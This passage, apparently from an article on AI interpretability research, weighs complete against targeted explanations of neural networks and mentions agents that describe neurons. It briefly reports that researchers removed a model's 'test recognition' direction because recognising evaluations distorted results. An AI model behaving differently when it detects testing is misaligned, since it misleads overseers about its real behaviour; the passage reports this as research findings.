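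We think a better argument for complete explanations is that targeted methods depend on knowing what to look for. Anthropic's researchers could subtract the direction for test recognition because they already suspected it was distorting the results. A full account of the mechanism could reveal problems that nobody had thought of. That is a reason to want one, but the evidence from GPT-2 and the attribution graphs suggests it is still a long way off. DeepMind's team did not call for ambitious work to stop, and said it couldn't rule out success with more time and investment.

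That work may be getting easier. Cammarata wants AI agents to run more experiments on a network's own neurons and circuits than human researchers could. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with his employer, Goodfire. Tigges and colleagues found that agents can already write useful descriptions of individual neurons. Agents would still have to explain how those neurons work together, and the IOI circuit shows how easily an explanation can score well on one task while missing parts.
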